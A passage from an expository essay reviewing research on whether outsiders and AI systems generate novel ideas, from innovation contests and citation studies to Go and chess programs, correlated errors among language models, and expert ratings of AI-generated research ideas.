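| People from a distant market (skaters helping either trade, or either trade helping skaters) | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Outsiders' ideas were more novel and less useful than insiders' ideas, and both differences grew with distance. The differences were small on average, but the outsiders' advantage in novelty was 0.41 standard deviations at the 85th percentile of novelty and close to zero at the 25th. Their disadvantage in usefulness was greatest for middling ideas and only 0.07 at the 95th percentile, where it could have been due to chance. The most useful ideas from outsiders were therefore about as useful as the most useful ones from insiders. The experiment doesn't show whether any single idea was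 both very novel and very useful.

Franke and colleagues give two reasons why outsiders might do better. Outsiders know solutions from their own market that are new to the other market, and they are less fixated on the other market's existing products. The experiment can't separate these reasons, and five minutes on the telephone is very different from doing research. Experts rated how good the ideas sounded, and nobody built the gear.

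Looking for inspiration in distant fields may not help an insider as much as bringing in an outsider would. *Inspiration Source Distance and Design Ideation* (2014) found that designers on an online platform had more creative ideas when they drew on sources conceptually closer to the problem, and this held across different design problems. A distant source probably helps less when the person using it doesn't know it well, which would explain why the crystallographer did better with crystallography than a toxicologist reading about it would have done.

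### Surprising papers and their authors

Published papers cover far more research than contests do. They also allow a different measure of success, the number of later papers that cite them.

The journal-pair study by Uzzi and colleagues, described earlier, found that papers did best when they put a few unusual pairings into otherwise conventional work. It measured papers, not people, so it doesn't show whether outsiders write the papers with unusual pairings. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) measured both, using 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

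They began by building a model of what researchers were likely to combine next. Each keyword belongs partly to each of several areas of research, and the model expects two keywords to appear together if they belong to the same areas and are both popular. In symbols, the expected number of papers with a combination *h* is

$$\lambda_h = \sum_d \prod_{i \in h} \theta_{id} \times \prod_{i \in h} r_i$$

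where θ<sub>id</sub> is the share of keyword *i* that belongs to area *d*, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the keyword's popularity. Suppose there are only two areas. If two keywords each belong 90% to the first area and 10% to the second, the sum is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If one of them instead belongs 10% to the first and 90% to the second, the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With equal popularity, the second pair should turn up less than a quarter as often as the first.

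Shi and Evans trained the model on papers up to a given year and tested it on the next year's papers. It could tell a real paper's keywords from a random set at least 95% of the time, so most research is quite predictable. They rated a paper as more surprising the lower the probability the model gave to its combination of keywords or cited journals. They calculated this separately for keywords, which show what a paper is about, and for cited journals, which show which fields it draws on.

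They called a paper a hit if it was among the most cited 10% of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely to be hits as a random paper, and those with the most surprising mix of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extreme on both were hits, about five times the rate for a random paper. The 1990 paper that introduced BLAST, a program for searching protein and DNA databases, was in the 97th percentile for how surprising its mix of journals was, but only the 15th for its keywords. It became one of the fifteen most cited papers of all time.

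Shi and Evans then compared three possible sources of surprising papers: authors who had worked in an unusual mix of fields, teams whose members came from an unusual mix of fields, and "expeditions," in which authors published in a journal far from their usual ones. All three were associated with a higher chance of a hit, expeditions most strongly. Papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The pattern was stronger in physics than in biomedicine. Patents showed no significant effect, perhaps because inventors cross fields so often that doing so no longer sets a patent apart.

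Papers with an unusual mix of journals were cited more but did not win more prizes. Papers that won a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine had surprising keywords, but a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans say this is because people in a single field usually give the awards and favour work within that field.

*Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reports that research combining distant disciplines has more impact, but it also describes earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, Dutch physics programmes that crossed disciplines drew fewer citations than programmes at the core of physics, although the gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted for differences in citation habits.

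### When a leading scientist dies

An outsider with a good idea might still be unable to get into a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for evidence of this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who had died mid-career with similar areas whose leading figures had lived.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.2% more on average. These extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited and to come from people new to the area.

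Deaths of this kind are close to a natural experiment, since they have little to do with the state of the field. The result suggests that capable newcomers had been staying away while the star was alive. The star need not have blocked anyone deliberately. Newcomers may have expected the star's circle to control the journals and grants, or thought the area's main questions were settled.

### The pivot penalty

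Other evidence suggests that researchers usually do worse outside their own area. Economists and data scientists have documented a "pivot penalty": the further a paper is from its author's previous work, the less impact it tends to have. They measured this distance by comparing the mix of journals each paper cited with the mix cited in the author's recent papers. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the work, praises the strength of the data and the breadth of the finding.

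Papers with large pivots received fewer citations across the whole distribution, and they were even more underrepresented among the top 1% and 0.1% than among ordinary successes. The penalty has grown over time. It appears in patents as well as papers, and it persists for large teams, teams with new co-authors and researchers with grants.

Part of the explanation is that successful papers combine novelty with ordinary knowledge, as Uzzi and colleagues found. Researchers who moved to a new area had too little of that ordinary knowledge. Papers with large pivots contained more unusual pairings of journals than other papers did, but much less conventional material.

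Scientists who change topic may differ from those who don't, so the researchers looked for events that pushed scientists to change. They identified 146,744 scientists who had cited one of 13,456 retracted papers before its retraction. Compared with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, this group made pivots that were 2.5 percentage points larger afterwards, and their rate of highly cited papers fell by 0.4 points. Among those who had relied on the retracted paper more than once, pivots grew by 3.7 points and the rate of highly cited papers fell by 0.7. This is better evidence than a correlation, but a retraction can also hurt these scientists in other ways, such as by making their earlier work look less reliable.

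The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists into a new area. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers concerned the disease. These papers appeared in better journals than other papers did, as one would expect given the wide interest in the subject. But the 45% of COVID papers that departed furthest from their authors' previous work appeared on average in worse journals than papers on other subjects by scientists who had stayed close to their previous work.

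Studies of specialization agree. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same biomedical researchers at different times and found that each paper received about 25% more citations when the researcher was one standard deviation more specialized. The benefit shrank as careers went on but never turned negative. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in roughly the first twelve years of their careers, and more often after that. Perhaps changing topic is easier after mastering one subject, though it is also less risky for established scientists.

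Citations may undervalue outsiders' work at first. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and are less likely to be highly cited in the short run. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined all the research articles that the Web of Science lists for 2001, and counted a paper as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. In the long run, the most novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1%, and their extra citations came mainly from other fields. The COVID comparison measured success by the journal's standing, so it may have undervalued the most novel papers. The Unjournal's reviewer also mentions the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation for the pivot penalty, and thinks the research gave too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. Slow recognition could account for some of the penalty, but probably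 not for a shortage of large pivots at every level of success.

### Why the findings disagree

One study found that distant expeditions are 3.5 times as likely as other papers to be hits, but the other found that large pivots are scarce among the most cited papers. These findings seem to conflict, perhaps partly because the studies measure distance differently. An expedition is distant when the authors publish in a journal far from their usual ones, while a pivot is large when they cite journals that they don't usually cite.

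A physicist who applies a familiar technique to a problem in biology, publishes in a biology journal and cites mainly physics makes a long expedition but a small pivot. If the physicist instead decides to become a biologist, reads the biology literature and writes a paper that cites it, the pivot is large, and the physicist is competing with biologists in their own field. The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem resembles the first case, as do the hard-working, narrowly focused outsiders who did well in Acar and van den Ende's study. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could test it by scoring the same papers on expedition length and pivot size.

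Journals and universities also filter outsiders before they can appear in the data. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who had moved an average distance from their earlier field were 5.3% less likely to get a place, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. Shi and Evans point out that they could examine only papers that had passed peer review. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, only the best of the outsiders' papers get published, and those will look better than average even if the typical attempt was worse, which would inflate the apparent success of expeditions. The pivot study has the same gap, so the true penalty for moving may be larger than it found.

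A group of outsiders can be valuable even if each member is unlikely to succeed. Suppose ten specialists each have a 5% chance of solving a problem and a hundred outsiders each have a 1% chance. If everyone's chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one specialist succeeds and a 63% chance that at least one outsider does. In practice the specialists' chances are probably not independent, because they learned the same methods and tend to get stuck in the same places. Once ten of them have failed, an eleventh may have much less than a 5% chance, while the outsiders' chances may hardly have changed.

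In the InnoCentive contests, solved problems had attracted 16.8 submissions on average, and unsolved problems 7.0. If the hours that solvers reported in the survey are typical, people spent roughly 1,200 hours for every problem solved, mostly on losing entries. Contest organizers can ignore that time because it isn't theirs, but a scientist deciding whether to change fields can't ignore the risk of wasted effort. A field can therefore benefit from letting outsiders in even when becoming an outsider is a bad choice for an individual scientist.

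The pool argument reconciles most but not all of the evidence. It explains how outsiders can solve problems that insiders can't, despite being worse on average. It doesn't predict that outsiders will write a large share of the most important papers, and on the pivot measure they don't.

### What an outsider brings

The studies suggest that the outsider's advantage has four separate sources. An AI system trained on a field's own literature could have some of them but not others.

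The best-supported explanation for outsiders' success is that they bring knowledge from elsewhere. Most winners in the contests adapted something that already existed, and Franke and colleagues expect the same of people from other markets. AI systems should be strong here if their training covered other fields, as it does for large language models. A system trained only on the literature of one field wouldn't have this advantage. A broadly trained system would have learned both the toxicology and the crystallography, but unlike the crystallographer, it would have to pick out crystallography as the relevant subject from thousands of others. A specialist from another field thinks first of her own methods, whereas the system may start with the methods usually applied to the problem, which are the insiders' methods. Asking it to approach the problem as a crystallographer might help, but the person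 asking has to know which field to name.

It is hard to separate the effects of different heuristics and different knowledge in these studies, because a person who has spent years in another discipline has both. Nobody has shown how much each contributed to the outsiders' success. An AI system that learned to solve problems by imitating a field's papers would start with that field's heuristics. Later training that rewards correct answers could give it others, and researchers can measure whether it does.

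Outsiders are also free of the field's beliefs and incentives. Psychologists have found that the first idea an expert thinks of can block better ones, and Jeppesen and Lakhani quote the sociologists Gieryn and Hirsh on the value of "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". Mathematicians have given a similar account of why specialists missed the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. An AI system that has read a field's literature can't be ignorant in this way. It has seen the field's assumptions repeated in thousands of papers, but few of the doubts that researchers express in conversation. It has no career to protect, so it escapes some of the social pressure. In the research on deceased scientists, such pressure seems to have kept able newcomers out. So AI systems might be good at pursuing ideas that insiders consider possible but unwise for their careers, and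 less good at ideas that insiders have wrongly dismissed as impossible.

The last source is self-selection. The people who entered the contests had looked at a problem and judged that they had something to offer, and this screening probably explains much of their success. An AI system usually works on whatever problem somebody gives it. It could skip this screening and try every problem, since its failed attempts use few resources, but then people or programs would have to find the few good answers among the bad ones. Firms on InnoCentive had about ten submissions to judge for each problem. If an AI system sent ten thousand, the firms would need another way to screen submissions, such as an automatic test or a system that could reliably identify which of its answers were worth submitting.

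## How differently AI systems solve problems

How much AI systems differ from people and from one another depends heavily on their training. Programs that learned a board game by playing against themselves depart from human habits of play. Language models learned mostly from human text, and their answers are more alike than one would expect from independent solvers.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go, by four games to one. People still discuss its 37th move in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

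Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of a player choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. A professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said AlphaGo calculated this figure. AlphaGo could estimate what a person would do because it had learned from thousands of expert games before improving by playing against itself. The figure is therefore only as accurate as AlphaGo's model of human players.

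Most legal moves in a Go position are unlikely to be played because they are bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and strong. People can find such moves too. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind says had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played as Move 37, and it helped him win his only game of the match. Move 37 is good evidence that a program can find a strong move that experts would overlook, but it doesn't show that a person couldn't have found it.

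An AI system can share many concepts with human players even if it has never seen a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that a search of the self-taught program's network found many of the concepts that human chess players use. Some of these concepts are presumably good ways to think about chess that any strong player will come across.

### How Go programs changed human play

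Professional Go players began studying with programs stronger than themselves soon after AlphaGo's victory, so their game records show how experts play after learning from a very capable and unusual system. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. For each move, they used a superhuman program called KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A smaller gap meant a better move. To measure novelty, they found the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game on record.

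The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the strong programs arrived, a novel move was on average 0.61 percentage points of winning chance worse than a comparable familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves improved by 0.52 points more than that, so the gap narrowed to about 0.09 points.

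Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Novelty still rose when they added 600,000 moves by a program to the records, dated just before 2016, so that copying those moves would no longer count as new. These tests make pure memorization unlikely, though a player could still have copied another program or KataGo's second choice. The study compares one period with another without a control group, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play.

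The evidence on how varied the new moves were is less encouraging. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied corner openings, the standard sequences of eight moves that players developed over centuries. They compared nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, before and after the first superhuman Go program became publicly available in February 2017. The most popular opening of the later period had almost never appeared before, and its share rose to 18.7%. But the combined share of the four most popular openings, which had been 8–13% for about fifteen years, rose to as much as 37%.

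Choi and colleagues also calculated a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all the openings, which rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. One divided by the index gives the equivalent number of equally popular openings, which fell from about 200 to about 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most popular openings accounted for 66.8% of play in the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% in the bottom tenth.

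These two results are compatible because a whole community can adopt the same new approach. In Go this does little harm if the new openings are better. In research it would do more harm, because a field whose members all consult the same adviser may abandon questions that only some of them would have pursued.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Move 37 was a single move, but in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for general ideas in AlphaZero's chess that people lacked, and then tried to teach people those ideas.

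When AlphaZero considers a chess position, its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction *v* in the space of these lists. They took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and a worse line that it had considered, and looked for the simplest *v* such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

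where *z*<sup>+</sup> are the activations along the chosen line and *z*<sup>−</sup> those along the worse one. The concept is then something that the good line has more of. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.

Most concepts found this way are either useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they kept a concept only if another AI system played better after studying positions that illustrated it. Second, they tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

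Four leading grandmasters, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved chess puzzles built on the surviving concepts. After a first set, they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
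|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the experiment was small and had no control group, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters may have learned the general style of AlphaZero's moves instead of the particular concepts. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped distinguish these explanations.

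The puzzles do illustrate how AlphaZero's play differs from human play. In one position, White's queen and rooks faced a weakened king, and most players would have pressed the attack. AlphaZero withdrew the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only way to keep its advantage. In another, it moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance and then retreated the bishop, because the pawn's new position made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. A grandmaster called part of one such plan "not natural".

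Schut and colleagues noticed that AlphaZero gave less weight than people to material (the value of the pieces on the board) and more to space and active pieces. They suggest that human players rely on principles they were taught, such as bringing the king to safety early, which limit the ideas they consider. AlphaZero also had no reason to win quickly or avoid complicated positions, whereas people get tired and run short of time. Many of its new concepts were familiar chess ideas that it combined in unfamiliar ways or applied where people wouldn't, so a lot of its novelty is recombination.

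### What a game supplies that research lacks

Self-play produced these departures because a program could try something odd and find out whether it worked. Go and chess have exact rules and a clear winner, which most research lacks. Each game also takes little computation, so a program can play hundreds of thousands of them.

Move 37 shows why it matters that Go has a clear winner. The commentators doubted the move, but their opinion had no effect on the game, and within a hundred turns the move had proved to be a good one. In much of science, expert opinion decides which ideas get tested, for example through grant review, so an idea that looks like a mistake may never be tried. Schut and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing chess, where it is easier to check that a new concept is useful than in science or medicine.

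Some research problems come close to having these features. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, which learned to prove formal mathematical statements with AlphaZero's methods, and AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs and found a new way to multiply matrices. In both cases a computer can score each attempt.

A fixed game also limits what kind of novelty is possible. AlphaZero could find new chess strategies but couldn't decide that another game was better worth playing. In Boden's terms, it was exploring a conceptual space, while opening a research direction often means changing the space. Hassabis makes the same distinction when he says true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

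### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Most AI systems that propose research ideas are language models, which don't learn from scratch by self-play. If different models made independent mistakes, some models in a team would get right what others got wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They compared each pair of models on two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

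When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, models agreed 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, but so did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. The regression for Helm implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

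These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong options in an exam are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, accurate models will also appear to make the same mistakes when they give the same correct answer. Measuring how much of the agreement comes from the questions would require people's wrong answers to the same questions.

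Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure, which they call CAPA. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every option, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

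The score can be used to calculate how much a second model adds to a first. Two models that each solve 80% of a set of problems together solve 96% if their failures are independent. On yes-or-no questions, two such models would agree 68% of the time. With a score of 0.5, they would agree 84% of the time. Each would then correct the other on only 8% of the questions, and together they would reach 88%. The second model would add 8 percentage points, half of what it would add if their failures were independent.

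Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, and a different network design did not seem enough to avoid it. If the trend continues, better models will be able to correct fewer of one another's mistakes.

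Two of their other experiments bear on whether solvers can build on one another's work. In one, a larger model learned from a smaller model's answers across 15 language tasks. It improved most on the tasks where the two had made different mistakes, which is some evidence that Hong and Page's baton-passing works between AI systems. In the other, one model judged whether other models' answers were right. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own. An LLM judge may therefore undervalue the unfamiliar answers that make a different solver useful.

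Both studies compare models with other models, and they compare answers rather than the steps that led to them. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Geirhos for the comparison between models and people. In that work, image-recognition systems trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. Goel and colleagues also used models available by early 2025, mostly without the long training on checkable problems that reasoning models now get. That training could make models less alike if they find different routes to right answers, or more alike if every developer uses similar problems.

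### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, so agreement between models is partly a sign of competence. Research ideas are more like open questions, which have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, picked 100, and gave each one 50 times to more than 70 language models. A separate program scored how close each pair of answers was in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones.

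Jiang and colleagues found that a model often gives similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, and that different models' answers also resemble each other. They call this an artificial hivemind. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave identical answers. In the best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers seemed to fall into two groups, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

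Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found serious problems with this evidence. The original study compared its results only with answers to different requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20–32% of these also scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

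They also repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. Time was one of the least varied topics, so it was a favourable example for the hivemind claim. The reported split into two groups, river and weaving, didn't hold up either. Of 750 answers about time, 80.5% compared it to a river, and the rest were scattered among sculptors, pickpockets, trains, glaciers and others. In data from the original study, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. This correction doesn't make the models look more original, since having one dominant idea is arguably worse than having two.

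The scattered answers show that the alternatives are already in the models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably produced more varied answers, though Jiang and colleagues had thought that changes to training would also be needed. It may be fairly easy to get variety out of a model if somebody thinks to ask for it.

Neither study asked people for metaphors about time, and people might well say "river" too. Kim and colleagues quote a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared language models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. That supports the worry about adding many AI systems to a field, but it doesn't show whether people would rarely give the models' most common answers.

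### Searching where scientists are not

If language models tend to produce common ideas, one remedy is to work out which ideas people are likely to have and look elsewhere. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, did this for materials and drugs. They built a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A computer then takes a random walk through the network, starting at a property such as ferroelectricity (electric polarization that can be reversed). It picks a paper that mentions the property, moves to one of that paper's materials or authors, picks another paper with that material or author, and so on. If the walk often reaches a material, somebody working on the property is likely to think of it, from their own past work or through a co-author.

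Walks like this predicted discoveries well. Sourati and Evans repeated an earlier study that had predicted new energy materials using only the text of papers. Adding information about who had worked on what roughly doubled the share of predictions that came true. For COVID-19 treatments, 36–38% of the predictions entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those based on text alone. Sourati and Evans also used the method to predict who would make discoveries. In two of the three energy problems, 40% of the 50 scientists it ranked highest published a discovery in the following year.

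The existence of a clinical trial shows that somebody thought a treatment worth testing, but it is little evidence that the treatment works. These results are therefore mainly evidence about scientists. A field's next discoveries depend a good deal on what its scientists happen to be working on, so good ideas far from anyone's work may go unnoticed for a long time.

Sourati and Evans also looked for ideas that scientists were unlikely to think of. They scored candidate materials and drugs on scientific plausibility and on distance from the scientists who might think of them, then combined the two scores with an adjustable weight. As they put more weight on distance, the candidates became less likely to appear in later papers, but their estimated quality stayed high for all except the most remote ones. For materials that turn heat into electricity, the estimate came from physical simulation.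 For COVID-19 drugs, it came from how close the drug's targets are to the virus's in a network of interacting proteins. Nobody made the materials or tested the drugs as part of the study, so these estimates are its only evidence that the remote candidates would work.

### The alien space of science

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, extended this approach from materials to research directions. They looked for ideas that are coherent but have low cognitive availability, meaning that researchers in the field are unlikely to think of them. They used 16,068 papers about language models from the main AI conferences.

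A language model first broke each paper into short statements of its methods. The researchers grouped statements that expressed the same idea, which gave 273 "idea atoms", and described each paper as a set of about three of them. They then trained two small models. The coherence model learned which atoms occur together in papers, by predicting each atom in a paper from the others before it. For a set *S* of atoms *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, its score is the average log probability

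$$C(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

To train the availability model, the researchers randomly split the atoms from each author's papers into two parts, and the model learned to recognize which parts belonged to the same person. It can then score how well a new combination fits each of 39,791 authors. A combination counts as available if it fits several authors well, so one prolific generalist isn't enough. In a two-way choice, the model picked the combination within a person's range about 66% of the time for authors absent from its training, compared with 50% for guessing, so its scores are imprecise.

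The final score of a combination is

$$F = (1-\beta)\,z_C + \beta\,z_U$$

where *z<sub>C</sub>* and *z<sub>U</sub>* are its coherence and unavailability, in standard deviations above the average candidate. For example, let a conventional idea have *z<sub>C</sub>* = 3 and *z<sub>U</sub>* = −0.5, and an odd but sensible one *z<sub>C</sub>* = 1 and *z<sub>U</sub>* = 2. With β = 0.2 the conventional idea wins by 2.3 to 1.2. With β = 0.7, the value that Artiles and colleagues chose, the odd one wins by 1.7 to 0.55. They scored all 3.35 million possible sets of three atoms, kept the top 300 and had a language model write each up as a short proposal.

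For comparison, they gave the full list of atoms to two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for novel but feasible combinations. Some runs asked for the 300 ideas in separate requests, and others asked for them all at once. The same language model wrote up the ideas from every method. In the table, "distinct ideas" is the effective number of different ideas among the 300, based on the atoms they share. The last column ranks research reports on the ideas from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

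| Method | Distinct ideas | Average expert rating | Average rank of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien sampling | 225 | 4.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Claude, all at once | 198 | not rated | not rated |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| Gemini, all at once | 183 | not rated | not rated |
| Random atoms | 250 | 3.75 | 0.30 |

Asking Claude for all its ideas in a single request, rather than separate ones, more than tripled their variety, which fits with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings on the wording of requests. Much of the similarity among ideas from separate requests was like the similarity among answers from people who can't hear one another. Even so, Claude and Gemini chose many of the same pairs of atoms, while alien sampling shared few pairs with either.

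Ten people with postgraduate training each rated one idea per method. Alien sampling scored highest for novelty and feasibility, and Claude scored highest for coherence and promise. Random combinations scored higher than Gemini's, which suggests that we can't learn much from so few ratings. It may also mean that a language model can make almost any three atoms sound like a sensible project.

Few of the ideas have been carried out. Artiles and colleagues ran ten from each method through an automated system that refined the idea, did limited experiments and wrote a report. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, compared the reports. Its choices matched those of individual experts on 68% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 58%. Reports on the alien ideas ranked slightly above those on Claude's ideas and far above those on the random ones, but ten short automated projects per method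 are weak evidence that a kind of idea is productive.

In these runs, Claude's research also became more homogeneous between the initial ideas and the finished reports. Two of its ten ideas were about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems), but eight of the ten reports were. The system had drifted back to a popular topic while refining the ideas. None of the alien ideas drifted in this way. Even when an idea starts out novel, the system carrying out the research may make it more familiar.

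The study also tested whether its scores could predict combinations in later papers. Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything with papers from before 2025, ranked 1.14 million combinations, and checked how many of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were among the top 10,000. The 2,424 included 1,411 that had never appeared in an earlier paper.

| Weight on unavailability (β) | 2025 combinations found | Never combined before | Never combined before, compared with chance |
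|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 | 2.4 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 | 3.2 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | none found |

With β = 0, the system found 2025 combinations at about 36 times the rate of chance, but new ones at only 2.4 times. This is close to the comparison between conventional and unusual ideas needed for Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model, and the system ranks the conventional ones far better. A moderate weight on unavailability helps, but at 0.6, near the value used to generate the alien ideas, the advantage over chance on new combinations almost disappears.

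The alien ideas may still be good. Ideas chosen because nobody is likely to think of them should be missing from the next year's papers, so the test can't distinguish a neglected good idea from a poor one. The model behind the coherence score was trained on published combinations, so a good idea may score low because the idea's parts have never been combined.

Published papers also leave out failed attempts, as Artiles and colleagues acknowledge, so a combination missing from the literature may be one that somebody has already tried and abandoned. The method also cannot invent a new atom, and in other fields a combination may be missing because researchers avoid it as dangerous. Two of the study's researchers founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas. Artiles and colleagues say the most important evidence would be whether ideas scored as coherent but unavailable turn into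 productive research directions over several years.

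## Expert ratings of AI-generated research ideas

A study with ten raters who each saw one idea per method is too small to settle whether AI systems have novel ideas. In the first large comparison, by other researchers, specialists rated AI ideas as more novel than ideas from fellow specialists, without knowing where the ideas came from. The advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas, and some ideas that had looked new turned out to be close copies of published work.

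### A blind comparison

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from an AI program with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. All the ideas were about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. Si and colleagues chose this topic because they wanted ideas that people could later test, and one person can carry out a prompting project in a few months with little computing power.

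Forty-nine researchers, most of them doctoral students, wrote one idea each. They had ten days and received $300, plus $1,000 if their idea scored in the top five. The AI ideas came from a program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 language model that is now several generations old. For each of seven topics, the program searched for relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. It discarded near-duplicates, expanded the strongest of the rest into full proposals and ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a separate set of the program's ideas by hand.

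Every idea followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. After this rewriting, experts in a small test did no better than guessing at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas, program's ranking | AI ideas, Si's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
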